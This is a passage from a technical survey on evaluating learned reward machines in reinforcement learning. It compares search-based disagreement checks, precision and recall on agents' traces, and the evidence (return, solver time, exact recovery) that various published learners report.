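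Xu and colleagues prove that such episodes eventually occur, because the agent takes a random action with some fixed probability at every step. They can take a long time to occur, however. Verginis and colleagues, who extend the algorithm to unreliable sensors, set this probability to 0.3 in their experiments. With four possible actions, the agent then takes any particular action that its policy would not choose with probability 0.075. If an undiscovered route begins with five such actions in a row, the agent takes all five in about two attempts in a million.

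### Searching for the shortest disagreement

If a reference machine and a map of the environment are available, no sampling is necessary. As in the section on exact counting, we can run the two machines side by side, but now together with the environment, and search all combinations $(s, u, v)$ of the agent's situation, the intended machine's state and the learned machine's state:

1. Start with the initial situation and the initial states of both machines.
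2. For each possible move, follow it in the environment and feed its label to both machines.
3. If the two machines pay different rewards, stop and report the route.
4. Otherwise, add the new combination to a queue unless the search has already visited it, and continue with the oldest one in the queue.

This is a breadth-first search, so the first disagreement it finds is one of the shortest. On the grid above, it finds the trace *bd* for the loose machine after 6 steps and *bad* for the strict machine after 10. If the queue empties before the search finds a disagreement, the two machines give the same rewards on every feasible trace.

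The search is small because a shortest route never visits the same combination of cell and machine states twice, so its length is at most the number of combinations. The grid has 20 cells, the intended machine has six states and the loose machine has four, which gives 20 × 6 × 4 = 480 combinations. Xu and colleagues prove a similar limit on the length of a shortest disagreement, $2^{|S|}(|R| + |H| + 2) - 1$, where $|R|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of states of the two machines. On this grid their limit is about 12.6 million, because the proof first makes the environment's automaton deterministic, which is necessary for counting traces but not for finding one. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses the same three-part combinations to prove how much of an expert's behaviour a learner needs to see. The proof removes loops from long routes,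 and the resulting depth is $|S|$ times the square of the largest number of machine states.

A small change to the search predicts whether an agent will exploit an error. Instead of stopping at the first disagreement, the search continues until it has found both the shortest overpaid route and the shortest correctly paid one. For a machine with a single reward at the end and an agent that never slips, the comparison is decisive:

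- If the shortest overpaid route is shorter, an optimal discounting agent takes it. For the loose machine on the grid, the two lengths are 6 and 10.
- If the shortest correctly paid route is shorter, the agent never uses the error.

When there are several rewards or moves are uncertain, length is not enough, and one has to compute the optimal policy over the same combinations. Moves are uncertain in the office grid of Xu and colleagues, for example, where the agent slips into each of two neighbouring cells with probability 0.05.

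### Checking the trained agent's own runs

Often no reference machine exists, but the environment still gives a reward, or a person can judge whether a run succeeded. We can then train the agent on the learned machine, let it act, and compare the two rewards at each step. Precision on the agent's own traces is the share of runs rewarded by the machine that the environment also rewards. For the loose machine, this estimate is 0.

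In a deterministic environment, a trained agent that no longer explores produces the same trace every time, so a person needs to judge only one run to check the machine. In a stochastic environment, the evaluator can use the agreement test from the section on test traces, but the result holds only for the policy that produced the runs. After the machine is corrected, the agent learns new behaviour, so the evaluator has to sample again.

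Measuring how much return the agent loses by training on the learned machine would be more informative. Toro Icarte and colleagues consider choosing among candidate machines by the return of their optimal policies, but this requires an optimal policy for each candidate, which they say "seems prohibitively expensive". Computation is less of an obstacle in evaluation than in search, because an evaluator has one finished machine, and usually someone has already trained an agent on it.

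However, the agent's own runs reveal only the steps that the learned machine rewards too much. With the strict machine, every run is *abd*, the environment and the machine give the same reward, and the estimated precision is 1, although the agent loses a third of its possible return on the grid. To find steps that the machine rewards too little, the evaluator needs runs from an agent that was not trained on it, such as one that acts at random or one that trains directly on the environment's reward.

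The search over combinations can also compare two candidate machines that both fit every recorded run, using one in place of the intended machine, to find a feasible trace on which they disagree. Trying that trace in the environment rules out at least one of them. If the agent had recorded only *abd*, the strict and intended machines would both fit, and the search would propose *bad*.

Shehab and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in a setting where the learner sees an expert's actions but no rewards or labels. Their algorithm looks for pairs of routes that about half of the candidate machines treat as leading to the same state and half do not, then checks how the expert behaves after each route. In a warehouse task, they kept 10,000 of more than 150,000 initial candidates, and the algorithm compared 100 sampled candidates at a time. It reached the correct solution in all 15 trials by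 the time the routes were 12 steps long, whereas randomly chosen routes had not narrowed the candidates usefully even at 20 steps. In a patrol task, the algorithm used 200 sampled candidates and succeeded in 96.6% of trials with routes of 13 steps. Random choice still left 378 candidates on average, compared with the 36 machines in the correct solution, which differ only in the names of their states and labels.

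## How studies of reward-machine learning judge their machines

Researchers who develop reward-machine learners usually design the test tasks themselves, so they have a reference machine and could measure precision and recall in the ways described above. Most instead report other evidence, such as the agent's return, the time a solver needs, or whether the learned machine matches the reference. How informative this evidence is depends on what the learner optimises, because different objectives lead to different errors.

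### Learners that fit the agent's own runs

Toro Icarte and colleagues (2021) developed their learner for agents that observe only part of their environment. It looks for a machine whose state helps to predict what the agent will observe next, not for the machine that best reproduces the rewards. For a machine state $u$ and a label $l$, let $N_{u,l}$ be the set of labels that came next, anywhere in the recorded runs, when the machine was in $u$ and the agent observed $l$. Among machines with at most a given number of states, the learner tries to minimise

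$$\sum_{\text{steps}} \log |N_{u,l}|,$$

where each step of the recorded runs contributes the term for its own $u$ and $l$.

Whether this objective leads to the right language depends on the labels. Suppose that, in the delivery example, the agent can go from any place to any other. If the label records only that a delivery took place, then coffee, mail or a delivery can follow any pick-up. The loose machine, the intended machine and a machine with a single state then all have the same sum. If the labels distinguish paid deliveries from refused ones, four labels can follow a pick-up in the loose machine's state "something", but only three can in each state of the intended machine, so the intended machine has the lower sum.

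Toro Icarte and colleagues judge their machines mainly by the return of agents that use them as memory. A high return shows that the machine tracks what the agent needs to know, but it does not show which label sequences the machine would wrongly reward.

Xu and colleagues instead look for the smallest machine that reproduces every reward in the counterexamples collected so far. They encode whether a machine with $n$ states can do this as a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. The variables describe where each label leads from each state, what reward the machine outputs, and which state it reaches after each recorded prefix. The search starts at $n = 1$ and increases $n$ by one until a machine fits.

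Preferring small machines favours merging states, so it tends to produce over-generalisation. Suppose the counterexamples are *abd* and *bad*, which earned the reward, and *d*, *ad* and *bd*, which did not. Three states before the delivery are enough to fit these runs, but every three-state solution rewards a delivery after any two pick-ups, including *aad* and *bbd*. The intended machine needs four states, and the solver will not try four until the agent has tried a run such as *aad* and received no reward. Because the agent trains on the faulty machine, it will soon try such a run if fetching the same item twice is quicker than fetching both. Errors that make the machine too strict can last much longer, as the previous section showed.

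Xu and colleagues report the agent's return and prove convergence. They also observe that the last machine in a typical run agreed with the true one on every attainable sequence. This compares the machines' languages, but only for that run. Verginis and colleagues, who adapt the method to unreliable labels, also rely on convergence and return. Their learner estimates the labels, rounds each estimate to "true" or "false", and restarts when the estimate has changed too much. The machine therefore has to fit a wrongly rounded label as if it were correct.

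Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) developed ISA, which sorts runs by how they end into goal, dead-end and incomplete traces, then uses a logic-programming system to find a smallest machine that classifies them all correctly. The incomplete traces keep the machine from accepting too early. For example, the incomplete trace *ab* rules out a machine that gives the reward as soon as the agent has picked up both items. Parac and colleagues, whose own method builds on ISA, report that ISA provably reaches a target machine after finitely many steps.

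Parac and colleagues also describe an over-generalisation that affects all learners of minimal machines. Suppose the agent has to fetch coffee before it can enter the office. The smallest machine that fits every possible run rewards the agent for reaching the office and leaves out the coffee. Return in this environment is perfect, as is any score restricted to feasible traces, but the machine is wrong once someone adds a door that lets the agent in without coffee. One remedy, which Hasanbeig and colleagues used in 2024, is to search for sequences that the candidate machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, and add them as negative examples. The search only covers sequences up to a chosen length, and the right length depends on the task.

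### What noise does to a learned machine

A learner that must reproduce every recorded reward exactly fails when the rewards are noisy. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) illustrate this with a mining task in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper. The agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market where prices vary. Two runs with identical labels can therefore earn different rewards, and then no ordinary reward machine fits both.

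Even if no label sequence occurs twice, the machine grows with the data. If ten successful deliveries each have a different label sequence and a slightly different reward, the machine needs ten different states just before the delivery, because a state can output only one reward for *d*. Such a machine is close to a prefix tree of the successful runs, so it is likely to under-generalise.

In a stochastic reward machine, each transition outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. Corazza and colleagues assume that the agent knows a bound $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can lie from the middle of its range. For symmetric noise, a machine is consistent with a run if every observed reward $r$ satisfies

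$$|r - \mu| \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the transition the machine takes at that step. They add this condition to the encoding of Xu and colleagues and use a solver that can handle real numbers. When a run contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to keep the structure and shift the means. Only if this fails does it search for a new structure, again starting with the smallest. Afterwards, it re-estimates each mean as the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards observed on that transition.

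The tolerance $\epsilon$ can hide real differences between rewards. Suppose a correct delivery earns between 0.7 and 1.3, with a mean of 1, and a delivery with only one kind of item earns between 0.7 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.8. All these rewards lie within 0.3 of 1, so the loose machine with a mean reward of 1 is consistent with every run. The learner chooses it because it is smaller than the true machine, and the reward for incomplete deliveries is then 0.2 too high on average. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have equal means if both fit into one interval of width $2\epsilon$. Under this assumption, they prove that the learned machine converges to one with the same mean reward as the true machine at every step. The theorem covers all label sequences, but runs can only provide evidence about the feasible ones.

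Their experiments measure the average reward over the last 100 episodes, in ten runs per algorithm, and do not measure precision or recall. On the mining task, their algorithm learned the best policy faster than a baseline that replays each counterexample 20 times and averages the rewards. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues timed out because it kept looking for larger machines. On a crop-farming task, their algorithm again found the best policy, while the baseline got stuck because the same run rarely occurred often enough to average. Without noise, all three algorithms did equally well. These results are good evidence that modelling the noise keeps the problem solvable, but they do not show how close the learned machine is to the true one after a finite number of runs.

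Errors in the labels are harder to handle because they change the trace itself. Parac and colleagues give an example in which a sensor is right 99% of the time, but only two of the 108 cells on the map contain a coffee machine. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is only 0.65, because the other cells cause many false alarms.

Their algorithm, Prob-IRM, draws ten concrete traces from each noisy one, according to these probabilities. Each distinct trace carries a penalty, which is larger if the trace was drawn more often. The learner minimises the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties of all traces the machine misclassifies. It can therefore dismiss an unusual trace as a sensor error, which ISA cannot do, but it can also discard valid behaviour that is rare. In the main experiments, the penalties add up to 3,200 and the learner ignores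 any trace with a penalty below 2, so it ignores even a valid trace if that trace carries less than 1/1,600 of the total.

Parac and colleagues construct a case in which this objective favours the wrong machine. An agent succeeds by visiting either *A* or *B*. The penalties total 10, each transition rule adds 6 to a machine's score, and the learner picks the machine with the lowest score. A machine that accepts both places scores 12. A machine that accepts only the more frequent one scores 6 plus the penalty for the other, which is at most 5. The learner therefore never picks the correct machine, however much data the agent collects. It can switch between "only *A*" and "only *B*", but the number of new traces needed for a switch grows over time and exceeds $10^{87}$ by the thousandth machine. In practice, it settles on one of these two machines, each of which rejects half of the correct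 runs. If both places are equally close, an agent trained with either machine earns as much as it would with the correct one.

Rare traces are a particular problem when the agent trains while the machine is being revised, because a good policy mostly follows one successful route. Prob-IRM therefore generates additional examples from its current machine. It lists all paths from the start to the accepting and rejecting states, takes every subsequence of each path, and uses the current machine to classify each one as goal, dead-end or incomplete. This keeps routes the machine has already learned in the data after the agent stops taking them.

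The 2024 version of the method did not have this feature. In the 2026 paper, it made learning substantially faster on a task with four coloured balls and sensors at 80% confidence. But Parac and colleagues measured the effect with learning curves, which do not show whether the final machines accept more of the valid traces. The generated traces can also preserve mistakes, since the current machine classifies them. For example, the loose machine would generate *ad* as a goal trace. Prob-IRM reduces this risk by giving generated traces a quarter of the weight of sampled ones, so that real failures can outweigh them.

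The main measure in all of these experiments is the undiscounted return, and none of the main results is a precision or recall. On three office tasks, Parac and colleagues averaged results over five sets of ten random maps. Prob-IRM matched agents with a handcrafted machine when the sensor confidence was 90% or 100%. At 80%, it fell behind on the hardest task, where the agent must visit four places in order. ISA did well without noise and much worse with it. When Parac and colleagues varied the number of places at 80% confidence, performance was high for up to three places, began to decline at four and dropped sharply at five.

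In one experiment, the learned machine earned a higher return than the handcrafted reference. The task was to bring coffee to the office, and all three relevant sensors were noisy. At every step there is a small chance that the coffee and office sensors both give false alarms, so with the handcrafted machine the agent's belief that it has finished builds up until the episode ends too early. The learned machine accumulates this belief more slowly. Return is a sensible basis for choosing a machine to use with these sensors, but it is a poor measure of similarity to the reference, because a different machine can score higher than the reference itself.

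### Solver time, state counts and exact recovery

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, mainly emphasise speed. Like Toro Icarte and colleagues, they study agents that observe only part of their environment, but they learn two machines: a reward machine that predicts rewards and a transition machine that predicts the next observation. In their example, an agent needs a key to enter a locked room, must visit a toilet there, and then earns a reward for sitting on a sofa. The smallest correct reward machine has two states, one for before the toilet visit and one for after. The agent also needs to know whether it has the key to plan its route. The reward machine does not record this, so the transition machine does.

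Both machines come from an adaptation of RPNI, the state-merging algorithm described earlier. Wu and colleagues compare it with two methods that translate the problem into another mathematical form, one using hidden Markov models and the other integer linear programming:

| Grid | Phases of the task | State merging | Hidden Markov model | Integer linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 3 | 1.3 s | 104.0 s | 5.3 s |
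| 4×4 | 4 | 3.9 s | over 6,000 s | about 5,500 s |
| 5×5 | 5 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

On the 4×4 grid, state merging is more than a thousand times faster than either alternative. Running time does not show whether the inferred machine is correct, since an algorithm that merges everything into one state is even faster. Wu and colleagues state that their algorithm inferred the correct automaton on the 5×5 grid, which is stronger evidence than the timing.

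For a random 25×25 grid, they also report the number of states. The full method finds a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two, from either 1,000 or 10,000 traces. It adds the transition machine's state to each observation before learning the reward machine. Without that step, the reward machine has 15 states with 10,000 traces and 218 with 1,000. The full method's result is the same for both numbers of traces, which suggests that more data would not change it. An agent that used the two machines learned the optimal policy.

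But a small machine is not necessarily correct. In the delivery example, the intended machine has four states before the delivery, the strict machine has three and the loose machine has two. A learned machine with fewer states than the smallest correct one must be wrong, but extra states may be harmless duplicates. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, which left out a different step, the transition machine had eight states instead of seven. The count does not show whether its predictions also differed.

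Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the smallest correct machine if the traces visit every state, use every transition, and contain a conflict between any two prefixes that lead to different states. Two prefixes conflict if the agent took the same action in the same place after each and got different results. Read literally, the last condition can never hold in the delivery example, because a delivery earns no reward in either the "coffee" or the "mail" state, so the two never conflict directly. The algorithm can still separate them if the log contains *aad* without a reward and *bad* with one, because merging "coffee" and "mail" would force it to merge the states reached by *aa* and *ba*, which do conflict. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is stricter than necessary. Counting how many pairs of states the log separates would be a useful check on real data.

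Shehab and colleagues (2026) report exact recovery, the strongest evidence in this group of studies. Their learner is given an expert's behaviour after every history up to some length. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A SAT solver then finds every combination of a machine and a labelling of the grid that satisfies these constraints. With all histories of up to nine steps on a 4×4 grid, the solver returned 12 solutions for the warehouse task and 36 for the patrol task, all renamings of the correct machine.

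This kind of result can be checked without a reference machine. The true machine satisfies every constraint, so it is always among the solutions. If all the solutions are renamings of one another, the learner has found the true machine. The argument holds only if the learner knows the expert's choices exactly and allows for enough states and labels.

The general guarantee from the previous section would require histories of 256 steps for the patrol task, which has 16 cells and four machine states. Nine steps were enough, but histories of that length produced about 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, which took up 24.76 gigabytes. The active algorithm needed 0.147 gigabytes and took about half as long (3,545 seconds compared with 7,186).

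Recovery covers a machine's transitions and labels, but a separate step has to estimate its rewards. Evidence of recovery therefore rules out errors in what the machine remembers, but the machine can still reward the wrong transitions. For example, changing the intended delivery machine to also reward *d* from "coffee" leaves its states and transitions the same, but the machine then rewards *ad*.

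### Machines written from a description

A language model can also write a reward machine without traces. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description and an image of a task and had it produce the machine, Python functions that detect the events, and a natural-language instruction for each state. A second model critiqued the output over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct the result. The agent then received the machine's rewards in addition to the environment's reward.

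The machine is not learned from a log, so errors come from how the model interprets the description rather than from too little data. Someone who writes "collect the coffee and the mail, then deliver them" probably does not care which is collected first, but a model could easily produce the strict machine, which requires coffee, then mail, then delivery. The detection functions can also be wrong, in which case a correct machine receives the wrong labels.

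Creus Castanver and colleagues evaluate the machines by training agents with them. On three long tasks in a grid world with keys, doors and boxes, their agent earned nearly the maximum reward, while the baselines learned nothing. In a Minecraft-like world, their agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the agent without a machine made little progress. Their agent also had higher success rates on most of the robot-arm tasks. All results are averages over three runs.

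Success here means that the agent finished the real task, so these results would reveal a machine whose rewards led the agent away from that task. They would not reveal the strict machine, because an agent that always fetches the coffee first also completes the delivery. The same is true of other machines that leave out valid alternatives.

Creus Castanver and colleagues used open models of different sizes to generate machines for 1,000 tasks, then asked another language model to score the machines' correctness. Larger models wrote syntactically correct machines much more reliably. But a syntactically correct machine can still accept the wrong language, and a critic or judge model that reads the same task description may misinterpret it in the same way as the model that wrote the machine. Comparing some of the machines with handwritten ones would show how often this happens.

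### Can return and exact recovery replace precision and recall?

The table summarises what each learner aims for, how its developers judged the result, and which errors that evidence could miss.

| Study | What the learner looks for | Main evidence | Errors that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues (2021) | best prediction of the next label | return | wrong rewards that the labels do not reflect |
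| Xu and colleagues | smallest machine that reproduces all counterexamples | return, convergence proof, agreement with the true machine in a typical run | valid routes that the agent rarely tries |
| Verginis and colleagues | the same, with estimated labels | return, convergence proof | the same, plus errors from wrong labels |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | smallest machine that fits goal, dead-end and incomplete traces | return, convergence proof | missing conditions that the environment happens to enforce |
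| Corazza and colleagues | smallest machine within the noise bound | reward in the last 100 episodes, convergence proof | differences in reward smaller than the noise |
| Wu and colleagues | smallest machines without conflicting predictions | solver time, number of states, one trained agent | both kinds, except where they confirm the correct automaton |
| Shehab and colleagues (2026) | all machines that fit an expert's choices | exact recovery up to renaming | wrong reward values |
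| Parac and colleagues (2024, 2026) | short rules with few misclassified traces | return compared with a handcrafted machine | rare but valid routes |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | a machine that matches a description | return, success rate, scores from a model | valid orders that the description leaves open |

Return can partly stand in for precision if it is computed from the environment's rewards and not the learned machine's. An agent trained on the loose machine delivers one item, and its true return drops to zero. A high true return is therefore good evidence that the agent has not found an error worth exploiting in that environment. It is weak evidence about errors on traces that the agent has no reason to produce, and these can matter when the map changes. Testing on many maps, as Parac and colleagues did, makes it more likely that the error is worth exploiting on at least one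 of them.

Return is a much weaker substitute for recall. In the grid example of the previous section, the strict machine reduced the best discounted return by about a third, but it would not reduce the undiscounted return at all. An agent that always fetches the coffee first earns 1 for every completed delivery, the same as an agent that picks the shorter route on each map. A study that uses undiscounted return could at least report how many steps the successful episodes take.

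A low return can also have causes other than a wrong machine. The agent may have explored too little, or its sensors may have misled it, as in the experiment in which the handcrafted machine lost. To check whether the machine is responsible, Parac and colleagues train another agent on the reference machine under the same conditions. If both agents fail, the learned machine is probably not the reason.

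Exact recovery doesn't require choosing a weighting, because a machine with the right states, transitions and rewards has precision and recall of 1 under all of them. But the test fails the strict machine, which is useful, along with a useless machine that rejects everything. Exact recovery is also mostly available for small problems, such as the 16-cell grids with four-state machines of Shehab and colleagues. Extrapolating from these to longer tasks would be risky, given how quickly Prob-IRM's performance fell between three and five places.

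Measuring precision and recall directly would be easy in most of these studies. In the office tasks of Parac and colleagues, a map has 108 cells, a learned machine has at most about a dozen states, and a reference machine for fetching coffee and mail needs six. There are therefore fewer than 8,000 combinations of a cell and the states of the two machines, so the search for the shortest disagreement described in the previous section would finish almost instantly on each map. Parac and colleagues have also published the machines learned in every run, so anyone could check whether the traces generated from the existing machine increase recall, as intended, or only help the agent to learn faster.
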